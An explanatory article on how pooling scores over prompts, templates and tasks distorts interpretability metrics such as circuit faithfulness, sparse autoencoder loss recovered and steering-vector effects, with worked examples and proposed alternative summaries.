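# How averaging changes interpretability metrics, and how to measure and report the variation it hides

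## What the metrics measure and where the averaging happens

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of it studies language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for coming next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers propose an explanation of some behaviour, or a tool for changing it, and measure how well it works. The number they report is nearly always an average over many smaller measurements, and the choice of what to average can change the conclusion.

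The relevant metrics are scores for circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. Most of what follows uses one small task as its example.

### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences that stop just before a name. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule finds it by listing the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

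The prompts come from 15 templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. Each template allows two name orders, labelled with A for the indirect object and B for the person who gives. The sentence above has the order BABA (John, Mary, John, Mary). Swapping the first two names gives the ABBA version, which begins "When Mary and John" and has the same answer, Mary.

The usual score on this task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive value means the model ranks Mary above John, and a difference of d corresponds to odds of e^d to 1 in favor of Mary. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the correct name higher on 99.3% of them.

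### Circuits and faithfulness

A language model of this type passes information through layers of components. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons process each token separately. The model can be treated as a graph, with the components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

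To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Ablation means replacing an internal activation (the vector of numbers that a component outputs) with another value, to remove the information it carries. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation), or its value on some other prompt (resample ablation). Wang and colleagues took averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the clue that one name occurs twice. Faithfulness compares the model after ablation with the intact model:

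> faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact ÷ logit difference of the full model

The ablated model reached 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% (3.10 ÷ 3.56). A score of 100% means the circuit matches the full model, and scores can go above 100% or below zero.

Papers compute this fraction differently. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) first subtract the logit difference of the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated, from both the numerator and the denominator, so a score of zero means that the circuit recovers nothing. If the empty circuit in the example still had a logit difference of 1.00, the same measurements would give 82% instead of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the type of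 ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, which it doesn't need to include under mean ablation.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation vector usually carries many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Each dictionary item is called a feature or latent, and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

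Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 of these networks, and their definitions are the common ones. L0 is the number of features active on a token. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. Loss recovered measures what the error costs the language model. The researchers put x̂ in place of x, let the model run on, and record its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. They also record the loss with x set to zero, as a floor:

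> loss recovered = (loss with x zeroed − loss with x̂) ÷ (loss with x zeroed − original loss)

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the activation zeroed, loss recovered is (10.0 − 3.2) ÷ (10.0 − 3.0), or 97%. Papers usually plot loss recovered against L0, because an SAE can reconstruct activations better by using more features per token.

Karvonen and colleagues consider that trade-off necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and they add scores for individual features. To score automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which of 14 text passages activate the feature. The feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

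### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards a chosen trait, such as honesty or flattery. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a standard method, starting with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other does not. For each question, they recorded the model's activation at the answer token under both answers and subtracted one from the other. The steering vector is the mean of these differences. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector to the activation at the last token of a new prompt.

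The score is again a logit difference, this time between the answer that shows the trait and the answer that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest measure of effect for one prompt:

> steering effect = logit difference with the vector − logit difference without it

Tan and colleagues summarise a dataset with a slope, which they call steerability. They average the logit difference over all test prompts at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a line through the seven means. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition. A least-squares slope is linear in the scores, so fitting a line to each prompt and averaging the slopes gives the same result. Faithfulness is a ratio, so averaging before or after computing it can change the result.

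### The levels of pooling

Pooling combines the scores of many units into one number, where a unit is anything that has its own score before pooling. Tokens are nested within prompts, prompts within templates, and templates within tasks, and each model is evaluated on a set of tasks. Features form a separate axis because one feature is active on many tokens and one token activates many features.

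| Level | Circuits | Sparse autoencoders | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a prompt | usually only the answer token counts | nearly every token in the text | only the answer token counts |
| Prompts in a template | same wording, different names | passages of ordinary web text, without templates | questions in one format |
| Templates in a task | 15 wordings in two name orders | none for the core metrics | which of A/B or Yes/No marks the target answer |
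| Tasks in a model | indirect objects, arithmetic, science questions | 35 classification tasks in *SAEBench* | 40 datasets in Tan and colleagues |
| Models | four language models in *MIB* | Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat |
| Features | none | 1,000 sampled features | none |

*SAEBench* computes loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, about 410,000 token positions, and L0 on ten times as many. Its interpretability score is averaged over 1,000 features, roughly 1.5% of the 65,000 or so in the largest dictionaries in the main comparison. Using more tokens would make loss recovered more precise but not the interpretability score, because its sample size is the number of features.

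Researchers also average before they compute a metric. A steering vector is a mean over training questions. Most automated methods for finding circuits give each edge an importance score on every prompt, average those scores over the dataset, and keep the top edges. Mean ablation also uses an average, which Wang and colleagues computed separately for each template because the same position in the sentence may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Pooling across templates would have blurred grammatical information that they wanted to preserve.

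### Which population?

Every average is taken over some population of units, so the first question about a reported score is which population it covers. In circuit research, the population is a dataset that someone wrote. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task such as addition is a human concept with no formal specification, and that researchers make it concrete with a set of examples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) similarly treats a task as a probability distribution over prompts.

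A small change in the dataset can change the average a lot. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time, such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The correct answer is still the indirect object, "Mary". But GPT-2 small's mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which it ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, that share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The near-perfect average was measured on the 15 original templates and is weak evidence about how the model performs on other sentences.

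A circuit's average score depends on the proportion of each prompt type in the dataset as well as on which types it includes. If a circuit scores 95% on BABA prompts and 75% on ABBA prompts, its average is 85% on an even mix and 91% on a dataset that is four-fifths BABA, even though the circuit and the model are the same. Researchers use the even mix by convention, not because English uses the two orders equally often.

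In averages across tasks, the weights can become extreme. Mueller and colleagues list about 40,000 indirect object prompts, 75,000 arithmetic prompts, 7,500 science questions and 260 simple multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice task would count for 0.2% of an average over all prompts but 25% of an average over the four tasks. Neither weighting is wrong, but they describe different populations. Mueller and colleagues also analyse the easy and hard science questions separately, because models' accuracy differs so much between the two sets. Gemma-2 2B, for example, answers 79% of the easy questions correctly and 59% of the hard ones.

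### Why scores differ between units

The individual scores behind an average will differ. The model may process the inputs in different ways, the measurement may be noisy, or the metric's formula may exaggerate small differences. These causes need different remedies, and we can't tell from the spread of scores alone which of them produced it.

An average can also hide real differences in mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt and grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters that matched the order of the names, ABBA and BABA, with no clear further division by wording. In BABA sentences the indirect object is the second of the two names, and the circuit appears to use this position, since several heads mark "Mary"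 as the second item in a pair. This cue doesn't help in ABBA sentences, where the same name-copying head receives different signals. The descriptions of these signals come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the surface wording. Breaking results down by name order would therefore capture the main division in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M.

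Sampling noise is the variation that comes from testing on one finite set of prompts rather than another equally suitable one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured its effect on circuits in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, found a circuit on each, and compared each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits differed even though the task was the same. A better way of scoring edges raised the overlap in many cases, so part of the instability came from the search method. Rai and colleagues account for sampling noise when they test whether a circuit from one version of a task works on another. They resample the test prompts many times to see how much a score varies by chance, and count a failure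 only when the score drops by more than that.

Because faithfulness divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, the same shortfall can produce very different scores on different prompts. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 0.2 below the full model's on each of two prompts. If the full model's difference is 4.0 on one and 0.4 on the other, faithfulness is 95% on the first and 50% on the second. Wu and colleagues trace most of the extremely poor scores on single prompts to small denominators. Collecting more data does not fix this distortion, because it comes from the division itself.

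The two name orders show how hard it can be to tell the causes apart. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit scores systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. A consistent gap is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the formula if the full model's logit difference is typically larger for one order. Franco and colleagues compared the circuits directly, without a faithfulness ratio, and the clusters they found make a difference in mechanism plausible, but do not show that this difference causes the gap in scores.

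### Average success and individual failure

The distinction matters in practice because people use models on one input at a time. Wu and colleagues give an example from subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing between forms such as "like" and "likes". They took the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. The first prompt's circuit instead gave the wrong forms 0.22 more probability, while the second prompt's own circuit favored the correct forms by 0.07. The two circuits shared only 13% of their edges, although a linguist would say both prompts involve the same task.

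Steering carries the same risk when it is used to make a model safer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that every method of building the vectors raised the mean logit difference. But the difference fell for between 29% and 43% of individual prompts, which means the unwanted answer became more likely. A developer who looked only at the mean would conclude that the vector works and miss these failures.

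## How the averaging formula changes a faithfulness score

Faithfulness is a fraction, so its average depends on whether researchers divide before or after averaging. For the same prompts, circuit and ablation, one formula can give 93% and another 257%.

### Two ways to average a ratio

Let m be the full model's logit difference on a prompt, c the logit difference with only the circuit intact, and r = c ÷ m the faithfulness on that one prompt. There are two obvious ways to pool many prompts:

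> ratio of means = (mean of c) ÷ (mean of m)
>
> mean of ratios = mean of (c ÷ m)

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means to get 87% for the indirect object circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences whose opening words mislead the reader, instead defines faithfulness as an average of normalized ratios. Both numbers go by the same name, although they can be far apart. Take three made-up prompts:

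| | Full model (m) | Circuit (c) | Gap (c − m) | Ratio (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 80% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 600% |
| Mean | 2.37 | 2.20 | −0.17 | 257% |

The ratio of means is 2.20 ÷ 2.37, or 93%. The mean of ratios is 257%, and the median ratio is 90%.

Since c equals r × m, the ratio of means is also an average of the ratios, but a weighted one:

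> ratio of means = (r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + … + rₙmₙ) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Each prompt's weight is its share of the full model's total logit difference. Prompt 1 gets 56% of the weight, prompt 2 gets 42% and prompt 3 gets 1.4%. In the mean of ratios, each prompt gets a third.

The distance between the two scores has an exact form. The covariance of r and m is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, and the mean of their product is just the mean of c. Dividing through by the mean of m gives:

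> mean of ratios − ratio of means = −Cov(r, m) ÷ (mean of m)

In the example, the covariance is −3.87. Dividing 3.87 by 2.37 gives 1.64, the gap of 164 percentage points between 93% and 257%. The two formulas agree when a prompt's ratio has no linear relation to the strength of the model's preference. The mean of ratios is higher when the circuit recovers a larger share on prompts where the full model barely prefers the right name.

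### Denominators near zero

Prompt 3 causes nearly all of the disagreement, because its ratio is extremely sensitive to m, the full model's difference. If m were 0.01 instead of 0.1 on that prompt, the mean of ratios would be 2,057%. If m were −0.1, so that the model scored the wrong name slightly higher, the mean of ratios would be −143%. The ratio of means would change much less, from 93% to 94% in the first case and 96% in the second.

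Real datasets contain such prompts. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name higher on 0.7% of indirect object prompts, so its logit differences fall on both sides of zero, and some will be very close to it. A larger sample doesn't help. If m has a positive probability density at zero and c does not shrink along with it, the expected ratio is not finite. The mean then doesn't converge, because a new prompt will eventually have a denominator small enough to move it again.

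The ratio of means can also be unreliable, but only when the average denominator is near zero. Suppose the full model favors the right answer by 1 logit on 51 prompts and the wrong answer by 1 logit on 49. Its mean logit difference is 0.02, so a circuit that favors the right answer by 1 logit on every prompt scores 5,000%. The mean on the indirect object task is 3.56, which is far from zero, but the mean could be close to zero on a task where the model is often wrong.

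Subtracting a baseline changes which prompts are affected. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single exam question. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. From both the numerator and the denominator they subtracted the model's performance on a corrupted question, one without the clue needed to answer it. The denominator is now small whenever the clue makes little difference, however confident the model is. They give three examples from a marketing exam:

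| | Full model | Full model, corrupted question | Circuit | Normalized ratio | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% | 0% |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% | 68% |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% | 0% |

On question 2, the circuit scores above 100% even though it does worse than the full model, because the model happened to do better on the corrupted question, which made the denominator negative. The mean of the three ratios is a respectable-looking 63%, while the ratio of means is about −210%. Wu and Barez drew the questions at random, but with only three questions and circuits of different sizes, neither average is good evidence about their method. The gap between the averages does show that a pooled ratio means little when the denominators differ in sign.

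The last column is the replacement that Wu and Barez propose:

> bounded score = 1 − |full model − circuit| ÷ |full model − corrupted|, or 0 if that is negative

Every score now lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can average over questions without one dominating the result. But the bound hides how badly a circuit failed. Questions 1 and 3 both score zero, although the circuit missed the full model by 0.14 on one and by 1.09 on the other. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative ratios unchanged because the sign carries information. The bounded score makes more sense for an average, and the signed ratio for a list or plot of individual prompts.

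### Errors that cancel

An average can mislead even when no denominator is small. Suppose the full model's difference is 2.0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 0.4 on one and 3.6 on the other. The ratios are 0.2 and 1.8. Their mean, their median and the ratio of means are all 1.0, a perfect score, but the circuit lost most of the model's preference on the first prompt and nearly doubled it on the second.

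The remedy is to drop the sign of each error before averaging. One way is to divide the average size of the gap by the average size of the full model's difference:

> absolute-gap score = 1 − (mean of |c − m|) ÷ (mean of |m|)

This score divides only once, after averaging, so a single small m can't inflate it, and errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Applied to both examples, the formulas give:

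| Formula | Three prompts (ratios 0.9, 0.8, 6.0) | Two prompts (ratios 0.2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 93% | 100% |
| Mean of ratios | 257% | 100% |
| Median ratio | 90% | 100% |
| Mean bounded score, without a baseline | 57% | 20% |
| Absolute-gap score | 79% | 20% |

A circuit can also match the model's average more closely without being a better circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the attention heads that lower the correct name's logit and the backup heads that take over when the main name-copying heads fail. The simpler circuit's mean logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their proposed circuit's was off by 0.46, so the simpler circuit scored better on the ratio of means. But when they also removed some of the shared heads from both the model and the circuit, the simpler circuit's logit difference fell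 much further below the model's.

### The spread behind the 87%

Miller and colleagues showed these problems in 2024 by re-examining the published indirect object circuit. When they calculated the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, the score was substantially higher than with the original formula. The covariance identity implies that the circuit recovers a larger share of the logit difference on prompts where the full model's preference is weaker, although a few extreme ratios are enough to produce that pattern.

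They also plotted each prompt's score. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An ordinary circuit can produce such a score when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the circuit's logit difference on a prompt is 3.10, its average value, the score reaches 20,000% when the full model's difference is about 0.016. In a set of 1,000 prompts, that prompt would raise the mean of ratios by 20 percentage points.

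Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that an ideal circuit should have a good average score and low variance across prompts, since otherwise the search for a circuit may partly consist of balancing very high scores against very low ones. They asked researchers to report the worst case alongside the average.

### Do the extreme scores matter?

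Wu and colleagues replied in 2026 that this variance is "largely benign". They measure unfaithfulness, |1 − r|, which is zero for a perfect match. Their m is the change in the full model's output when the clean prompt replaces a corrupted one, and c is the same change when only the circuit is free to respond. Their main example is subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, on prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". The corrupted version makes the first noun singular, so m measures how far the model's preference shifts towards plural verbs.

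Wu and colleagues tested whether averaging during the search causes the spread, since a circuit built from average edge scores may suit some prompts better than others. They searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, aiming for 826 edges each time, but the extreme scores remained. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but on one it reached about 20, an error about twenty times as large as the behaviour itself.

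They then compared two rank correlations. Across prompts, unfaithfulness goes down as the size of m goes up, while the plain gap |c − m| goes up. So where the ratio looks very bad, the circuit's output is usually close to the full model's, and the ratio is large because its denominator is tiny. They checked this on three tasks, two small models and a range of circuit sizes, and also with circuits built from averages within a template.

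The pattern has exceptions. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, which the authors attribute to templates where nearly every prompt already had a good score. In a task about completing a range of years, the plain gap first rose with m and then fell, so for that check they dropped the prompts in the top 30% of the range of m. This matters little for their argument, which depends only on prompts with a small m rarely having a large gap.

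Scores for single prompts are also noisy in another way. On the prompt with the worst score, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and then shot up to around 80 as the circuit grew, although adding edges ought to help. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit may compute something quite different from the model and still agree with it on one input by coincidence. To smooth this out, they define a pessimistic version:

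> pessimistic unfaithfulness at size k = the highest unfaithfulness at size k or any larger size

Pessimistic unfaithfulness can only fall as the circuit grows, which makes trends easier to see. The trends were the same with the ordinary score, but noisier. Pessimistic unfaithfulness is less suitable for describing one particular circuit, because the value may come from a much larger one.

### Selective contribution scaling

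A small denominator makes any given gap look worse, and the gap doesn't shrink in proportion to m, which would have kept the ratio unchanged. Wu and colleagues explain this with a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. Their search method scores each edge by its contribution to the output. The most important edges contribute much more on a prompt with a strong response than on one with a weak response, while the contributions of the many minor edges hardly change.

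Suppose, for simplicity, that edge contributions add up. On a strong prompt, ten main edges contribute 0.38 each and a hundred minor edges contribute 0.002 each, for a total of 4.0. A circuit made of the ten main edges keeps 3.8, or 95%. On a weak prompt, the main edges contribute only 0.02 each and the minor edges are unchanged, so the total is 0.4. The circuit leaves out 0.2 on both prompts, but on the weak prompt that is half of the total, so it keeps only 50%.

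The measurements are consistent with this explanation. On prompts with a smaller m, the scores were spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of the total and its unfaithfulness was higher. These are again rank correlations, which describe how contributions change between prompts but not why the model works this way.

However, minor edges that all push in the same direction can't explain the most extreme scores. If every contribution is positive, a circuit keeps between 0% and 100% of the total, and its unfaithfulness never exceeds 1. A score of 20 requires something else, such as omitted edges that push the other way. If the circuit's edges contribute +0.30 and the rest −0.29, the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's ratio is 3,000%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* interprets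 a score of 348% as a sign that the circuit lacks many important features with a negative effect. Including weaker features slowly brought the score towards 100%, but this only modestly supports that interpretation, since any circuit must reach 100% once it contains the whole model.

This affects whether the variance is benign. In the last example, the circuit is off by only 0.29, but it has a clear preference while the full model has almost none. The edges that the circuit leaves out would explain why the full model's preference is so weak.

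### The case for the ratio of means

Wu and colleagues recommend using the ratio of means for a whole dataset. One of their two reasons is that it matches how researchers find circuits. Averaging an edge's gradient-based scores over prompts is equivalent to scoring the edge once on the summed behaviour, and the ratio of means evaluates that same sum. This makes the evaluation consistent with the search, but it doesn't show that the sum is the right target. They acknowledge that researchers could instead divide each prompt's contribution by its own m during the search, which would fit the mean of ratios.

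Their other reason is that high unfaithfulness on prompts with a small m is an artefact, so a good score should give those prompts less weight. The ratio of means does this, but their formula adds up the signed gaps before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. In the three-prompt example, it gives an unfaithfulness of 7%, although the average absolute gap is 21% of the average logit difference. The absolute-gap score gives prompts with a small m equally little weight, without letting gaps cancel.

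### Failures that the reply leaves open

The reply shows that an outlier score of 20,000% is not evidence that a circuit behaves very differently from the model, and that an unbounded mean of ratios is a poor headline number for data that contains such scores.

Small denominators are probably too rare to cause the 50-point interquartile range, which describes the middle half of the prompts. If GPT-2 small's logit differences were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 3.56 and 0.7% of them below zero, only about 4% of prompts would have a difference below 1. At a typical denominator of 3.56, a spread of 50 points corresponds to almost 1.8 logits. The finding that plain gaps grow with m also suggests that small denominators aren't the cause, because the largest misses in logits tend to occur where the model's response is strong, and dividing by m makes them look smaller.

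Some failures are also systematic. For example, the circuit scores higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Circuits can also fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared which name the model and the circuit each ranked higher, separately for prompts the model got right and wrong. Under mean ablation, the indirect object circuit scored 95.6% on a ratio of means with a baseline subtracted. It made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer.

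This can hardly change the ratio of means, because errors are rare and a prompt on which the model prefers the wrong name has a negative m, usually close to zero. If the average difference on these prompts were −0.5, the 0.7% of prompts that are errors would together have a weight of about −0.1%.

A defender of the "benign" view could answer that circuits reproduce errors less often than correct answers because errors are close calls, which any small disturbance will flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching right and wrong answers on the model's margin between its top two choices. In some settings, the difference in margins accounted for the whole gap. For one Llama-3.1 circuit on hard science questions, matching the margins lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. On the indirect object task, however, circuits still reproduced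 errors less often than correct answers in every configuration they tested.

They also found some of the missing components. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced on a separate test set from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of matched size did less well, as did biasing the output towards the wrong name. The result shows that a circuit can lack components that matter on prompts with almost no weight in the ratio of means. It doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, who studied circuits tailored to each prompt rather than this hand-built one.

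Changing the weights during the search helped less. In a separate test with an automated search method, Zhang and colleagues gave the model's errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Choosing a formula

The choice between these formulas depends on what the score is for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make this argument for two other kinds of explanation: feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input mattered, and rationales, which pick out the parts that mattered. They write a faithfulness measure as three choices:

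> faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν selects the altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ measures the model's response in each comparison, and A combines the measurements into one number. One common measure deletes the words listed in an explanation, records how far the model's score drops, and takes the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form, of which seven use a mean and one uses a correlation. They prove that some of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that the general idea of faithfulness does not determine ν, ℓ, or A.

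The framework covers changes to a single input and excludes interventions inside the model, so it applies to circuits only by analogy, though the analogy is still useful. Shanklin and colleagues orient each assessment so that higher is better, and they require that raising one never lowers the combined score. A raw circuit ratio doesn't fit, because 180% is no better than 100%, but the negative of the absolute gap between the circuit's and the full model's performance does. The mean, the median and the minimum all meet the requirement, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

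Shanklin and colleagues consider the form of an explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. Their test case is the notice that a US lender must send to explain why it refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method averages over the orders in which the factors could be added, so it assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors. A notice with room for two reasons would then list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than any other single correction. The average divides responsibility sensibly, but it doesn't show an applicant which correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the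 aggregation rule itself to future work.

For circuits, the ratio of means suits claims about total behaviour, such as how much of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name a circuit of 26 heads preserves. It also suits comparisons between search methods that optimise the same sum. However, it gives the most weight to prompts with a strong preference and lets errors cancel, so the absolute-gap score should appear beside it. Weighting every prompt equally makes sense when each prompt represents one use of the model, but the per-prompt score then needs a bound or a stated rule for excluding small denominators.

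A median describes the typical prompt and isn't distorted by outliers, however large, but it can also hide real failures. A circuit that reproduces the model perfectly on 60% of prompts and recovers nothing on the other 40% has a median score of 100%.

The worst case is the right summary when a single failure would be serious, for example if engineers plan to edit a circuit in a deployed model and need to know that it accounts for the behaviour on every input. The worst ratio is a poor way to find that failure, since it usually belongs to the prompt with the smallest denominator. In the three-prompt example, prompt 3 has the worst ratio, but prompt 2 has the largest gap in logits. A worst-case summary should therefore report the largest gap, or the number of prompts on which the circuit and the model choose different answers. The largest gap cannot shrink as researchers test more prompts,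 so the 95th percentile of the gap is easier to compare between datasets of different sizes.

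## Pooling over prompts: one circuit for a mixed set of inputs

Most circuits now come from automated searches, which average over prompts before anyone computes a faithfulness score. If a model handles some prompts one way and the rest another, the search can combine parts of both mechanisms into a single circuit, and the score may not show this.

### How a search finds a circuit

Most searches follow the same steps:

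1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the clue to the answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted version has a third name in place of the second "John".
2. Score each edge on each pair. The score is the change in the logit difference when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
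4. Rank the edges by the absolute size of their averages and keep the top ones.
5. Ablate the remaining edges and measure the circuit's average faithfulness on new prompts. If it misses a target, often 80%, add edges and test again.

Computing exact scores requires a separate run of the model for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so researchers usually estimate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's score by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with that activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the normal one.

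*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeats, is a typical example. It scores attention heads and multilayer perceptrons instead of edges, averages the scores over 500 pairs, ranks the components by absolute score, and enlarges the circuit until faithfulness reaches 85%. It then repeats the whole search five times on fresh samples. This tests whether the result depends on the sample, but each of the five circuits is still based on averaged scores.

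A made-up dataset with two types of prompt, A and B, shows what the averaging step can do:

| Edge | Score on type A | Score on type B | Average, half type A | Average, 5% type A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only on A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Used only on B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Opposite effects | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Minor, used on both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the search keeps two edges. On the even mix, it keeps the edges for A and B, a combination that matches neither type of prompt. It drops the edge with opposite effects, although that edge matters on every prompt. When only 5% of the prompts are of type A, the edge for A ranks last. The final test can also fail to reveal the merger, because a circuit with both mechanisms can score well on both types.

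### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues produced such mergers on purpose. They used the indirect object task, addition, entity binding (recalling which object is in which box) and sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names). For each pair of tasks, they searched for one circuit on 600 prompts from the first task, one on 600 from the second, and one on 600 split evenly between the two. Each circuit kept the top 5% of the model's edges, and they tested it on 200 new prompts from each task.

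On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding, where it did worse than ablating everything. The entity binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. A reader who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that it joins two mechanisms.

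| Tasks A and B, model, method | Circuit from A, on A / on B | Circuit from B, on A / on B | Mixed circuit, on A / on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and entity binding, Llama, EAP-IG | 0.92 / −0.17 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Indirect object and sequence completion, GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 0.63 / 0.24 | −0.47 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Entity binding and sequence completion, Qwen2.5-7B, EAP-IG | 0.80 / 0.26 | −0.02 / 0.62 | 1.25 / 0.50 |
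| Arithmetic and entity binding, Llama, EAP | 0.92 / −0.13 | 0.02 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.08 |

With EAP-IG, the pattern held in all ten combinations of model and task pair. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The mix can be uneven. On GPT-2 small, a search with only 30% indirect object prompts gave a circuit 88% as faithful on that task as one found using only those prompts.

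The edges show the same pattern. In the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding, 28% of the edges also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score of 0.92. More than half of the arithmetic circuit was apparently unnecessary, which would explain how two mechanisms fit into a circuit the size of one.

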